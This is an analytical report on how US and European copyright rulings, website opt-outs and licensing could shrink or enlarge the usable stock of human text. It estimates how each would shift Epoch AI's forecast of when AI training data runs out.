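# How copyright outcomes bear on forecasts that AI will run out of training data

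## How Epoch AI estimates when human text will run out

Developers train large language models on text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. One token is about 0.8 of an English word. The model predicts each successive token in the dataset, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make later predictions slightly better.

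Larger models have needed more text because adding parameters works best when the training data grows too. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much data as the company's older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla performed better, although the two runs used about the same compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP). That work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and developers with more compute have increased the size of both their models and their datasets. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a few hundred billion words in 2020, and four years later Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

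The supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than AI developers' demand for it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated when demand will catch up. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made the first estimate in *Will we run out of data?* The team rebuilt it in 2024 under the same main title, and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) summarised the new result. Supply means the data stock, which is all the human-written public text that exists at a given time. The forecast date is the year in which a single training run would use all the text in the stock that is worth using. This is close to the data wall, the point at which a shortage of new human text would slow the improvement of models, but the two may fall in different years.

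### Counting the text

The 2024 version starts from Google's index because there is no catalogue of the whole web. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, from common to rare, and compared the number of pages Google reports for each with how often the word occurs in RefinedWeb, a large cleaned sample of web pages. If a word appears in one in a thousand sampled pages, and Google reports 300 million pages containing it, the estimated size of the index is about 300 billion pages. The estimates from individual words are noisy. Their median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, the free web archive that many developers use, has about 75 billion unique addresses.

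A page holds about 7,000 bytes of text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages come to roughly 440 trillion tokens. Epoch AI ran this calculation as a simulation, drawing each input from a range, and the median result was about 510 trillion tokens.

Epoch adjusts this raw figure in two ways to get the effective stock, which the rest of the forecast uses. Developers discard most of the text they collect, and Epoch assumes they keep between 10 and 40% of it. They can also train on the kept text more than once, which Epoch treats as multiplying it by three to five (two to five in the 2024 summary). With the geometric mean of each range, 20% and 3.9, the 510 trillion raw tokens become about 400 trillion effective ones. Repetition therefore restores most of what filtering removes, so the forecast depends heavily on the evidence that repetition works.

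That evidence comes mainly from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the dataset). In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times over, while a twin read 178 billion different tokens once. The first ended with a loss, the measure of prediction error, only 0.5% higher. From all the runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that a repeated dataset is worth:

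$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the unique text, $R$ the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5 times. The total never exceeds 16 times the unique text, however long training continues. Epoch AI's factor of three to five corresponds to between three and six epochs, well within the range where repeats count for nearly as much as new text.

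Newer measurements put the value of repeated text slightly lower. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text and found that a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. After that, the value drops faster for larger models if the amount of text stays the same. Over four epochs on a billion tokens, the average repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for a model with a billion. Four passes were therefore worth between 3.4 and 2.8 passes over new text, at or just below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But repeated tokens hold their value longer when a model gets more tokens per parameter, as frontier models do: they fall to half value after about ten epochs instead of four or five. All of the models tested were tiny by commercial standards, so the factor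 for a frontier run is still an informed guess.

### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of how large training datasets will become. One continues the historical trend, in which the datasets of notable language models have grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of $10^{0.38}$, or about 2.4).

The other projection starts from compute. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. If the developer follows the Chinchilla rule, $N$ equals $D/20$, the compute is $C = 6D^2/20$, and the dataset size follows:

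$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

A training run of $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the paper's estimate for GPT-4, would need 13 trillion tokens. The amount of data needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the text. This compute-based projection tracks the historical one until about 2030 and then flattens, because power supply, chip production and money limit the size of training runs. For each year, the final forecast averages the two projections' probabilities that datasets will stay below a given size.

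Epoch AI's median estimate is that demand for human text will overtake supply in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used all the available text would need about $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's records. Compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would close the gap in just under three years.

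This forecast assumes that developers train the best model they can with their compute. Many instead overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than is optimal for that compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users. Raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold takes $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, and Villalobos and colleagues found that this brings the date forward by a year, to 2027. With hundredfold overtraining, the text would have run out in 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about tenfold.

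The effective stock is given as 300 trillion tokens in some places and 400 trillion in others. The 2024 summary's headline estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 400 trillion figure is where the curves cross in 2028, after four more years of writing. The square-root formula also gives 400 trillion for $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP. Growing from 300 to 400 trillion in four years requires about 7.5% growth a year, close to the 7% that the team estimated for language data in 2022. Some of the gap may be due to rounding. The gap makes little difference to the date, since demand grows from 300 to 400 trillion in about four months.

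Models could keep improving after training datasets reach the size of the available stock of human text, because developers could add parameters while the dataset stays the same size. In the paper's toy model, this takes much more compute but yields the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. Progress continues for another three to six years, at a slowing rate.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

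The 2022 version made separate estimates for high-quality and low-quality text. High-quality text meant books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that had passed some filter, such as upvotes from readers. Villalobos and colleagues put it at about 9 trillion words and expected developers to exhaust it before 2026, most likely in 2024. They estimated low-quality text, which is most of what people post online, at between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words, and expected it to last until some time between 2030 and 2050. The top of that word range came from the two theoretical models they trusted least.

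The predicted date for running out of high-quality text made headlines after the Epoch team had stopped believing it. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported in April 2024 that Stanford's annual AI Index had just included the prediction of a shortage by the end of that year, and that the leader of the Epoch study did not expect companies to feel one before the end of the decade.

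Two findings had raised the estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. Penedo and colleagues, who built RefinedWeb, showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than hand-picked collections of books and papers. Because web text is much more plentiful, this alone raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold. The repetition experiments then raised it by a further factor of two to five. Both findings concerned what developers can do with existing text, not how much people write, and similar findings could move the date again.

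### What developers have used since

The 2024 forecast can now be compared with actual training datasets. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and multiplying by 2.4 a year gives 36 trillion for 2025 and about 86 trillion for 2026. The 2025 figure was almost exactly right. In Epoch AI's table of training datasets, Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion, some of them from images. Other large models that year used fewer, including Kimi K2 (16 trillion) and GLM 4.5 (23 trillion).

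The comparison is weaker for 2026 because the table ends in August 2025 and some of the most important developers don't report dataset sizes, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini Ultra. One entry does exceed 86 trillion tokens, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion. That figure is unexplained and seems inconsistent with the 23 trillion listed for a smaller model in the same family, which OpenAI released on the same day, so it is poor evidence of a trend. The square-root formula gives 41 trillion tokens for Grok 4, based on its compute of about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP.

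Datasets may have fallen behind the projection. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the scaling of pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on most of its text. Companies had run short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. If the largest datasets are closer to 40 trillion tokens than to 86 trillion, demand is about ten months behind the projection.

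In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI still puts the stock of public human text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and still expects that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030. It also expects there to be enough data overall until then, because images, video and synthetic data (training data that a model produces) can make up the shortfall. As an example of how the data used in training is changing, the report cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written material for its reasoning training and generated trillions more from them. Growth in the use of human text may therefore slow before the text runs out.

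### Adding a term for copyright

The main model does not adjust for copyright. An indexed page counts towards the stock whether it is out of copyright, its owner is suing an AI company, or its owner has posted an opt-out. An opt-out is a statement that the text may not be used for AI training, placed for example in robots.txt, the file that tells automated crawlers which pages they may fetch. Villalobos and colleagues mention the law only when discussing private messages, whose use "probably would face legal challenges", though they add in an impact statement that there are strong arguments for paying creators. The usable stock, meaning the text a developer can obtain and lawfully train on, is smaller than the stock they estimate.

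A term for it is easy to add. Let $D_0$ be the size of the largest dataset today and $S$ the effective stock. Demand reaches supply after $t$ years, when $D_0 \times 10^{0.38t} = S$, which gives

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(S/D_0)}{0.38}$$

If the law removes a fraction $f$ of the stock, $S$ shrinks to $(1-f)S$, and the date moves earlier by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)}{0.38}\ \text{years}$$

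Both $S$ and $D_0$ have dropped out, so the answer is the same for a stock of 300 trillion tokens as for one of 400 trillion. Only the growth rate of demand matters, and Epoch AI has published several estimates of it. If compute grows fivefold a year, the square-root formula implies that data demand grows 2.2-fold a year. *AI in 2030* gives 2.7, and the institute's page on dataset trends gives 3.7. The table gives the shift in months for the 2024 paper's rate and for the lowest and highest alternatives.

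| Share of stock lost | Demand grows 2.2× a year | 2.4× a year | 3.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 10 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 21 | 19 | 13 |
| 90% | 34 | 32 | 21 |

Even large losses of text bring the run-out date forward only a little. Losing half the stock would move it up by exactly one doubling of demand, which takes nine and a half months at the 2024 rate. Fivefold overtraining, which developers choose for purely commercial reasons, moves it up slightly more.

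The rule also applies when a developer gains text, and the 2024 paper can be used to test it. In that paper, Epoch AI considered adding posts on closed platforms such as Facebook and the contents of messaging apps, each on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion. That is nearly six times the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, so the rule gives a delay of two years, compared with the paper's estimate of about a year and a half. The most likely reason for the gap is that Epoch started from an upper estimate for the indexed web, roughly 1,000 trillion tokens. From there the total triples, and the rule gives a delay of a year and a quarter. The inputs are too rough to expect agreement closer than about half a year.

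The rule's most doubtful assumption is that all text is equally valuable. Most web text fails the quality filter. If owners withdraw pages that developers would have discarded anyway, the loss is close to zero, even if those pages make up a large share of the web. If they withdraw mainly newspapers, books and journals, the loss is larger than a count of tokens suggests. The fraction $f$ should therefore be a fraction of the effective stock, which is much harder to measure than a share of websites. Developers also can't simply make up the loss by repeating the remaining text more often, because the effective stock already includes three to five epochs of repetition.

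The other assumption is that demand grows steadily while supply stays fixed. In that case, the gap closes by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, and losing half the stock would bring the date forward by nine and a half months. Supply does grow a little, and at 7% a year the gap would close by 0.35 orders of magnitude annually, so the same loss would bring the date forward by a little over ten months. A slowdown in demand would matter more. If datasets grew by only 50% a year, the loss would bring the date forward by about twenty months.

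## What court rulings add to the usable stock and take from it

US developers that copy text without permission rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some such copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use (including whether it transforms the original), the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the work's market. By June 2026 copyright owners had filed more than 100 suits against AI companies, and the outcome of most depends on fair use, according to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), an article for a trade group of copyright owners. The possible outcomes would affect the supply of text very differently.

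| If courts decide that | Developers keep | Developers lose | What acquires a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| training is free | everything they can obtain | nothing | nothing |
| training is free if the developer obtained its copy lawfully | the open web and any book they buy | pirated libraries, and perhaps pages behind technical barriers | one copy of each book, at the shop price |
| training needs a licence | text that is out of copyright or openly licensed | works whose owners refuse or can't be found | works whose owners will sell |

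Since February 2025, federal judges have reached some version of each.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites such as Library Genesis. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

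Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on each of these uses separately in June 2025. He found that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each file replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned and the company did not share the files. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and buying some of the same titles later did not excuse the earlier downloads.

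That left Anthropic facing a trial over damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. It settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files.

The settlement covered about 482,000 works, or roughly one for every fifteen pirated copies. Many of the other files were duplicates, or their owners had not registered the copyright in time to qualify. Registration matters for web text too. US law automatically protects almost everything people post online, but an owner who has not registered a work before someone copies it generally can't collect statutory damages. Few people register blog posts or forum comments. A ruling against developers would therefore expose them to statutory damages for much less of the stock than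 copyright covers.

Seven million books of 100,000 words each hold about 0.9 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's count of web pages mostly excludes these book files. Even if it included them, losing them would bring the run-out date forward by less than a week.

### How the ruling enlarged the supply

Epoch AI's count also doesn't include most printed books, which a developer can add without permission under Alsup's reasoning. After selling a paper book, a publisher has no control comparable to a website's opt-out, and the buyer may lend the book, resell it or cut it up. Ebook shops, however, usually license their books under contracts that can forbid copying.

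Anthropic's purchases are the best-documented case. In 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world", according to Alsup's order. Evidence about other buyers is thinner. The news site 404 Media tracked a shipment of books to an Amazon facility, but a delivery address is weak evidence of how many books a company is scanning, or why. ISBNdb, a company that sells data about books, has denied ever buying or scanning books for training.

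Developers would want to buy printed books because doing so would cost far less than what the settlement paid per work. At 0.8 words per token, a trillion tokens is 800 billion words, or 8 million books of 100,000 words. At the settlement's rate of about $3,000 a work, those books would cost $24 billion. If a bulk buyer paid $5 for each second-hand copy and another $10 for cutting, scanning and text recognition, the total would be $120 million, or 1/200 as much.

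The settlement behind the $24 billion figure compensated owners for past copying, under the threat of statutory damages, and gave Anthropic no right to use the books in future. The figure therefore doesn't estimate the cost of licences, which could be much lower because an owner selling permission has no such threat to bargain with.

The book length assumed here may be too low. In 2025 Harvard's library released a dataset of about 983,000 public-domain volumes containing 242 billion tokens, or nearly 250,000 per volume, twice the assumed figure. Library volumes tend to be longer than paperbacks, and scanned text in some languages takes more tokens. At 250,000 tokens per book, a trillion tokens would require 4 million copies, and every cost above would halve.

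Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. They would hold 16 trillion tokens at the shorter length and 32 trillion at the longer one. Epoch AI multiplies its web page tokens by about 3.9 to allow for repeated training. With the same factor, the books would add 60 to 125 trillion effective tokens if developers kept every one. That would enlarge the effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens by between a sixth and two-fifths and, by the rule for converting stock into time, delay the run-out date by two to five months.

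No developer will get all of that. Google counted separate editions of the same work, and many titles survive only in libraries that will not let anyone cut up their copies. Ten million purchased books, a more plausible number, would delay the date by five days to two weeks. Books may be worth more than this suggests, because editors have checked the text and a single argument or story can run for hundreds of pages, which is rare on the web.

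### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria considered the source of the copies relevant, but did not treat it as a separate wrong that would defeat fair use for training. Under that approach, the pirated text stays usable, although the authors could still pursue a claim that Meta had uploaded books to others while downloading them.

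Meta won largely because the authors had argued their case badly. Tests could not make Llama reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books, and Chhabria rejected their claim to lost licence fees. He thought a third argument, market dilution, was much stronger, but the authors had barely raised it and offered no meaningful evidence for it. According to this argument, a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones, so human authors sell less even if the model never copies a sentence. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that his ruling affected only these thirteen authors.

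Alsup had dismissed the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria replied that a model can produce far more competing text, far faster, than any class of pupils could. Neither judge had sales data. Copyright owners who want to win on dilution will have to show that sales in a category fell as machine-written books entered it, and that training on their works contributed to the fall.

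If market dilution claims succeed, whether developers must pay for text would depend on its genre. Romance and spy novels look vulnerable to dilution, since one can easily replace another. Old forum threads have hardly any market to dilute. News falls somewhere between. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that news organisations must prove either that chatbots use their prose as well as the facts, which nobody can own, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism. Chhabria did not expect a loss in court to stop training, reasoning that developers would find a way to pay for the works if they needed them as badly as they claimed.

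### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The Third Circuit's decision of 29 September 2026 was the first from a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned a search engine from Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed. Ross wanted to answer lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free for anyone to use. Its system needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions.

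A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross Intelligence, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions were based on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law, linked to the passage it summarises. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) noted that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross had therefore taken the editors' matching of questions to answers as well as their wording.

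*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) describes how Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the district court, first refused to decide fair use without a trial, then reversed himself in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. His ruling covered 2,243 headnotes. Westlaw's editors try to keep each one under 800 characters, so together they come to less than half a million tokens. Ross's lawyer put the whole collection at 28 million headnotes, which would be about 5.6 billion tokens, or 1/70,000 of the effective stock. Even that is a negligible amount of text, but other courts may apply the ruling's reasoning to much more.

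Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and had never shown them to customers. Jacobs (2026) reported in *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* that the court called this use an intermediate step towards a competing product and found it "minimally transformative at best". Ross's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the company competed directly with Westlaw.

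Mills presents the decision as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the material exists or is emerging. The opinion's own summary of its holding is narrower. There, Montgomery-Reeves relies on Ross's aim of competing directly with Thomson Reuters by using its material for a very similar purpose, and does not mention licensing. The court considers licensing under the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Mills quotes it as finding that the market for headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing", even though Thomson Reuters had no outside licensees and had used the headnotes to train its own search tool. An emerging market can therefore count against a developer, but the court did not hold that it is always enough to defeat fair use.

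Ross's lawyer told the Third Circuit that the licensing argument was circular, because after any fair use an owner could claim to have planned the same thing (*Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, oral argument transcript, 2026). Alsup and Chhabria had both rejected claims for lost training fees on similar grounds. If other appeals courts side with the Third Circuit, each licensing deal will become evidence that a market exists, making it harder for developers to use similar text for free. This would affect news archives and scientific journals first, because their owners already have buyers, and personal websites least.

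The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative and only returned existing passages. That distinction could help either side in later cases. A chatbot developer can argue that producing new text makes its use more transformative than Ross's. Copyright owners can answer that the new text dilutes the market for their works, which a search engine quoting judges could not do. Other differences also limit the precedent. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the argument that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the larger suits, and that Ross competed more directly with the owner. Novelists would have a stronger claim than Thomson Reuters on the nature of the work, but a weaker one on direct competition.

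Two advocacy groups disagree about the result. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees the decision as a threat to chatbot developers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use. It objects most to the handling of the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If the doctrine covered headnotes, anyone could train on them, and perhaps on other brief summaries of facts or law.

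Both groups think the decision weakens fair use, but they disagree on whether it should. Madigan's warning matters more for the data stock, since the merger doctrine hardly affects novels or long articles. The warning applies best to a product that serves the same purpose as its source, such as a chatbot that gives subscribers news they would otherwise get from a newspaper. Most web pages have no such competing product, so the decision changes little for them.

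### Pending cases and foreign courts

The Third Circuit's decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Copyright owners have filed most of the large suits over generative AI in California and New York, where judges may follow the decision but don't have to. Lawyers expect those courts to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. As of October 2026, no US appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Bartz will not produce such a ruling, because the case settled.

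A suit that Canadian news publishers filed against Anthropic on 19 October 2026 could affect more text than either Bartz or Ross. Mills reports that the publishers accuse the company of scraping their sites in breach of the terms of service and of getting around technical protections, which US law can punish separately from the copying. If they win, courts could bar developers from training on pages they reached by getting around a barrier, even if those courts consider training fair. Publishers would then have a reason to put up more barriers, and the usable stock would shrink even if no court required a licence for training.

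A Munich court added a different constraint in November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, after OpenAI's models reproduced song lyrics almost word for word. It held that lyrics a model has memorised are copies inside the model, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining does not cover them. That month the High Court in London took nearly the opposite view in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes image generators. It held that a model that stores no copies of its training images is not itself an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the UK, so the court did not decide whether training in the UK would be lawful.

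The Munich approach could reduce the usable stock without barring any text from training. The estimate of the effective stock is based on repeated training, which makes models memorise more of the text. Suppose developers cut four passes to two to keep models from memorising protected text. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, each page would be worth about 2 pages of fresh text instead of 3.7, and the data would run out almost nine months sooner. Developers could avoid much of that loss by filtering model outputs or by limiting repetition only for the works models are most likely to memorise, such as lyrics and famous books.

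## How opt-outs and licences change the usable stock

Website owners can withdraw text from training without winning a lawsuit. They can name unwanted crawlers in robots.txt, forbid scraping in their terms of service, or hire a network company to block crawlers. Whether developers have to comply depends on the method and the country.

### Where an opt-out binds

A robots.txt file can give each crawler different instructions. A newspaper can allow Googlebot, which indexes pages for Google's search engine, and block GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. Its rules also apply to crawlers rather than to uses of the text, so an owner who objects to all AI training has to find and list every company's crawler. Blocking Common Crawl's crawler shuts out academic researchers as well as AI developers.

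In the US, robots.txt is only a request. Terms of service are a contract and can forbid anyone from training AI on a site's content, but crawlers don't expressly accept them, and copyright law can override them. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided Bartz, dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public posts, partly because X's terms conflicted with federal copyright law.

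EU law gives opt-outs more force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For online text, the owner should make the reservation by "machine-readable means". After a valid reservation, a commercial developer needs a licence. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes robots.txt as legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research. A reservation written in ordinary prose is less certain to be valid. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court rejected a photographer's claim over such a reservation because software available in 2021, when the copying took place, could not reliably act on it.

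The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Under a voluntary code of practice that details this requirement, signatories promise to follow robots.txt when crawling, not to get around paywalls, to avoid sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright, and to honour other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that owners widely use. The robots.txt promise covers only crawlers that a company runs or commissions. If a company uses a dataset that someone else collected, ordinary copyright law applies.

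Nobody has settled which other signals count. The European Commission started a consultation to draw up a list of accepted signals, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). Almost a year later, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) said there was still no agreed standard and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026), written for a technology industry group's website, warned that mandatory but ineffective opt-out systems would make AI development harder and more expensive.

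EU rules may not reach training that takes place elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice could decide whether they do, and whether the mining exception covers model training, in Like Company v Google. But *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the court that the training questions are hypothetical, since nothing suggests that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. The judges don't have to follow this advice, but if they do, both questions will stay open.

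### How much text opt-outs cover

The best-known measurement is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the websites behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. The researchers examined the 2,000 sites that contributed the most tokens to each dataset (3,950 after removing overlaps), and 10,000 sites chosen at random from the 10.1 million found in all three. They used the Internet Archive's saved copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

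"Consent in Crisis" (2024) counted a site's text as restricted under robots.txt if the file fully blocked at least one of seven organisations, among them OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. By that measure, owners had restricted about 5% of all tokens in the C4 training dataset, up from about 1% a year earlier, and at least 28% of the tokens from its largest and best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

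No single developer faced all of these robots.txt blocks. Among C4's largest sites, they blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 26% of the tokens and Meta's from only 4%. The terms-of-service figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, much wider than that of the robots.txt figure, because it relies heavily on a small random sample of minor sites.

Longpre and colleagues forecast, roughly correctly, that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4% of tokens by April 2025. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found that applying the opt-outs in force in January 2025 removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of English web pages that a classifier rated as educational. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, gives the same figure for English and 4% for other languages.

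Later in 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the million most visited websites in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. Of these sites, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. More than 20% of the pre-2024 FineWeb-Edu tokens they sampled came from pages that now bar Common Crawl. That is far above the 8% from a few months earlier, but they sampled only from the top million sites, which probably block crawlers more often than smaller ones.

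The table puts these shares through the rule for converting lost stock into time, with demand growing 2.4-fold a year.

| Text lost | Share | Run-out date moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| C4, robots.txt, 2024 | 5% | 3 weeks |
| FineWeb-Edu, robots.txt, January 2025 | 8% | 5 weeks |
| FineWeb-Edu from popular sites, August 2025 | 20% | 3 months |
| Largest C4 sites, robots.txt, 2024 | 28% | 4 to 5 months |
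| C4, terms of service, 2024 | 45% | 8 months |
| Hypothetical rule that leaves a tenth of the stock | 90% | 2.6 years |

The 28% row would apply to the whole stock only if the largest sites held all the text worth training on. The figure in the terms-of-service row could be between four and a half months and a year, given its margin of error.

Opt-outs alone would remove far less than 90% of the stock. A loss that large would require a law that treats silence as refusal. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding sites that had opted out removed about 2% of it. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt the team had on record would have removed about 96%, although many of the sites without a record may have had no objection. The European Parliament called for new rules on AI training in March 2026, according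 to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026), so the EU's current reliance on opt-outs may not last.

### Why the real loss may differ

Restricted sites tend to hold better text than average. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of those with low ratings. If text from restricted sites passed Epoch AI's quality filter twice as often as other text, the restricted 5% of C4 would correspond to almost 10% of the effective stock, and the shift in the forecast date would grow from three weeks to six. FineWeb-Edu had already been through a strict filter, and its 8% loss is consistent with an adjustment of about that size.

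News matters less than its reputation suggests because it makes up so little of the data. Highly factual outlets supplied 0.46% of the tokens in a 2020 release of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn, and 0.26% in a 2025 release. Over roughly the same period, the share of FineWeb rated educational rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

Copies made before a site opts out reduce the effect of the opt-out. Common Crawl follows the robots.txt in force when it visits a page, so a site that added a block in 2024 still has its earlier pages in the archive. The shares in the table are calculated as if developers delete such copies, but few do. EU law lets developers keep lawfully made copies for as long as they need them for text and data mining. If developers keep all their existing copies, an 8% opt-out rate removes only 8% of new text. With the stock growing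 7% a year, that brings the date when training data runs out forward by about two days for each year that passes.

Some crawlers also ignore the file, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. *terms.txt* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, caught the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler. Perplexity's tool looks up pages to answer questions, so this isn't evidence about training. But if a chatbot fetches a page for a user and the developer later trains on the conversation, the page's text enters the training data even though the site blocked the training crawler.

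Site owners who don't trust crawlers to obey robots.txt can have a network refuse their connections. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network now blocks AI agents by default from pages with advertising on newly registered sites. In the US, bypassing such a block carries more legal risk than ignoring robots.txt, so network blocks could reduce the usable stock more than the audits of robots.txt suggest.

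### Models trained only on permitted text

Fan and colleagues measured how respecting opt-outs affects model performance, which token counts can't show. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu as published averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8%, which is no real difference. Also removing every site on a list of 1,158 news publishers cut another 4% of the tokens, and the model trained on the rest averaged 42.6%.

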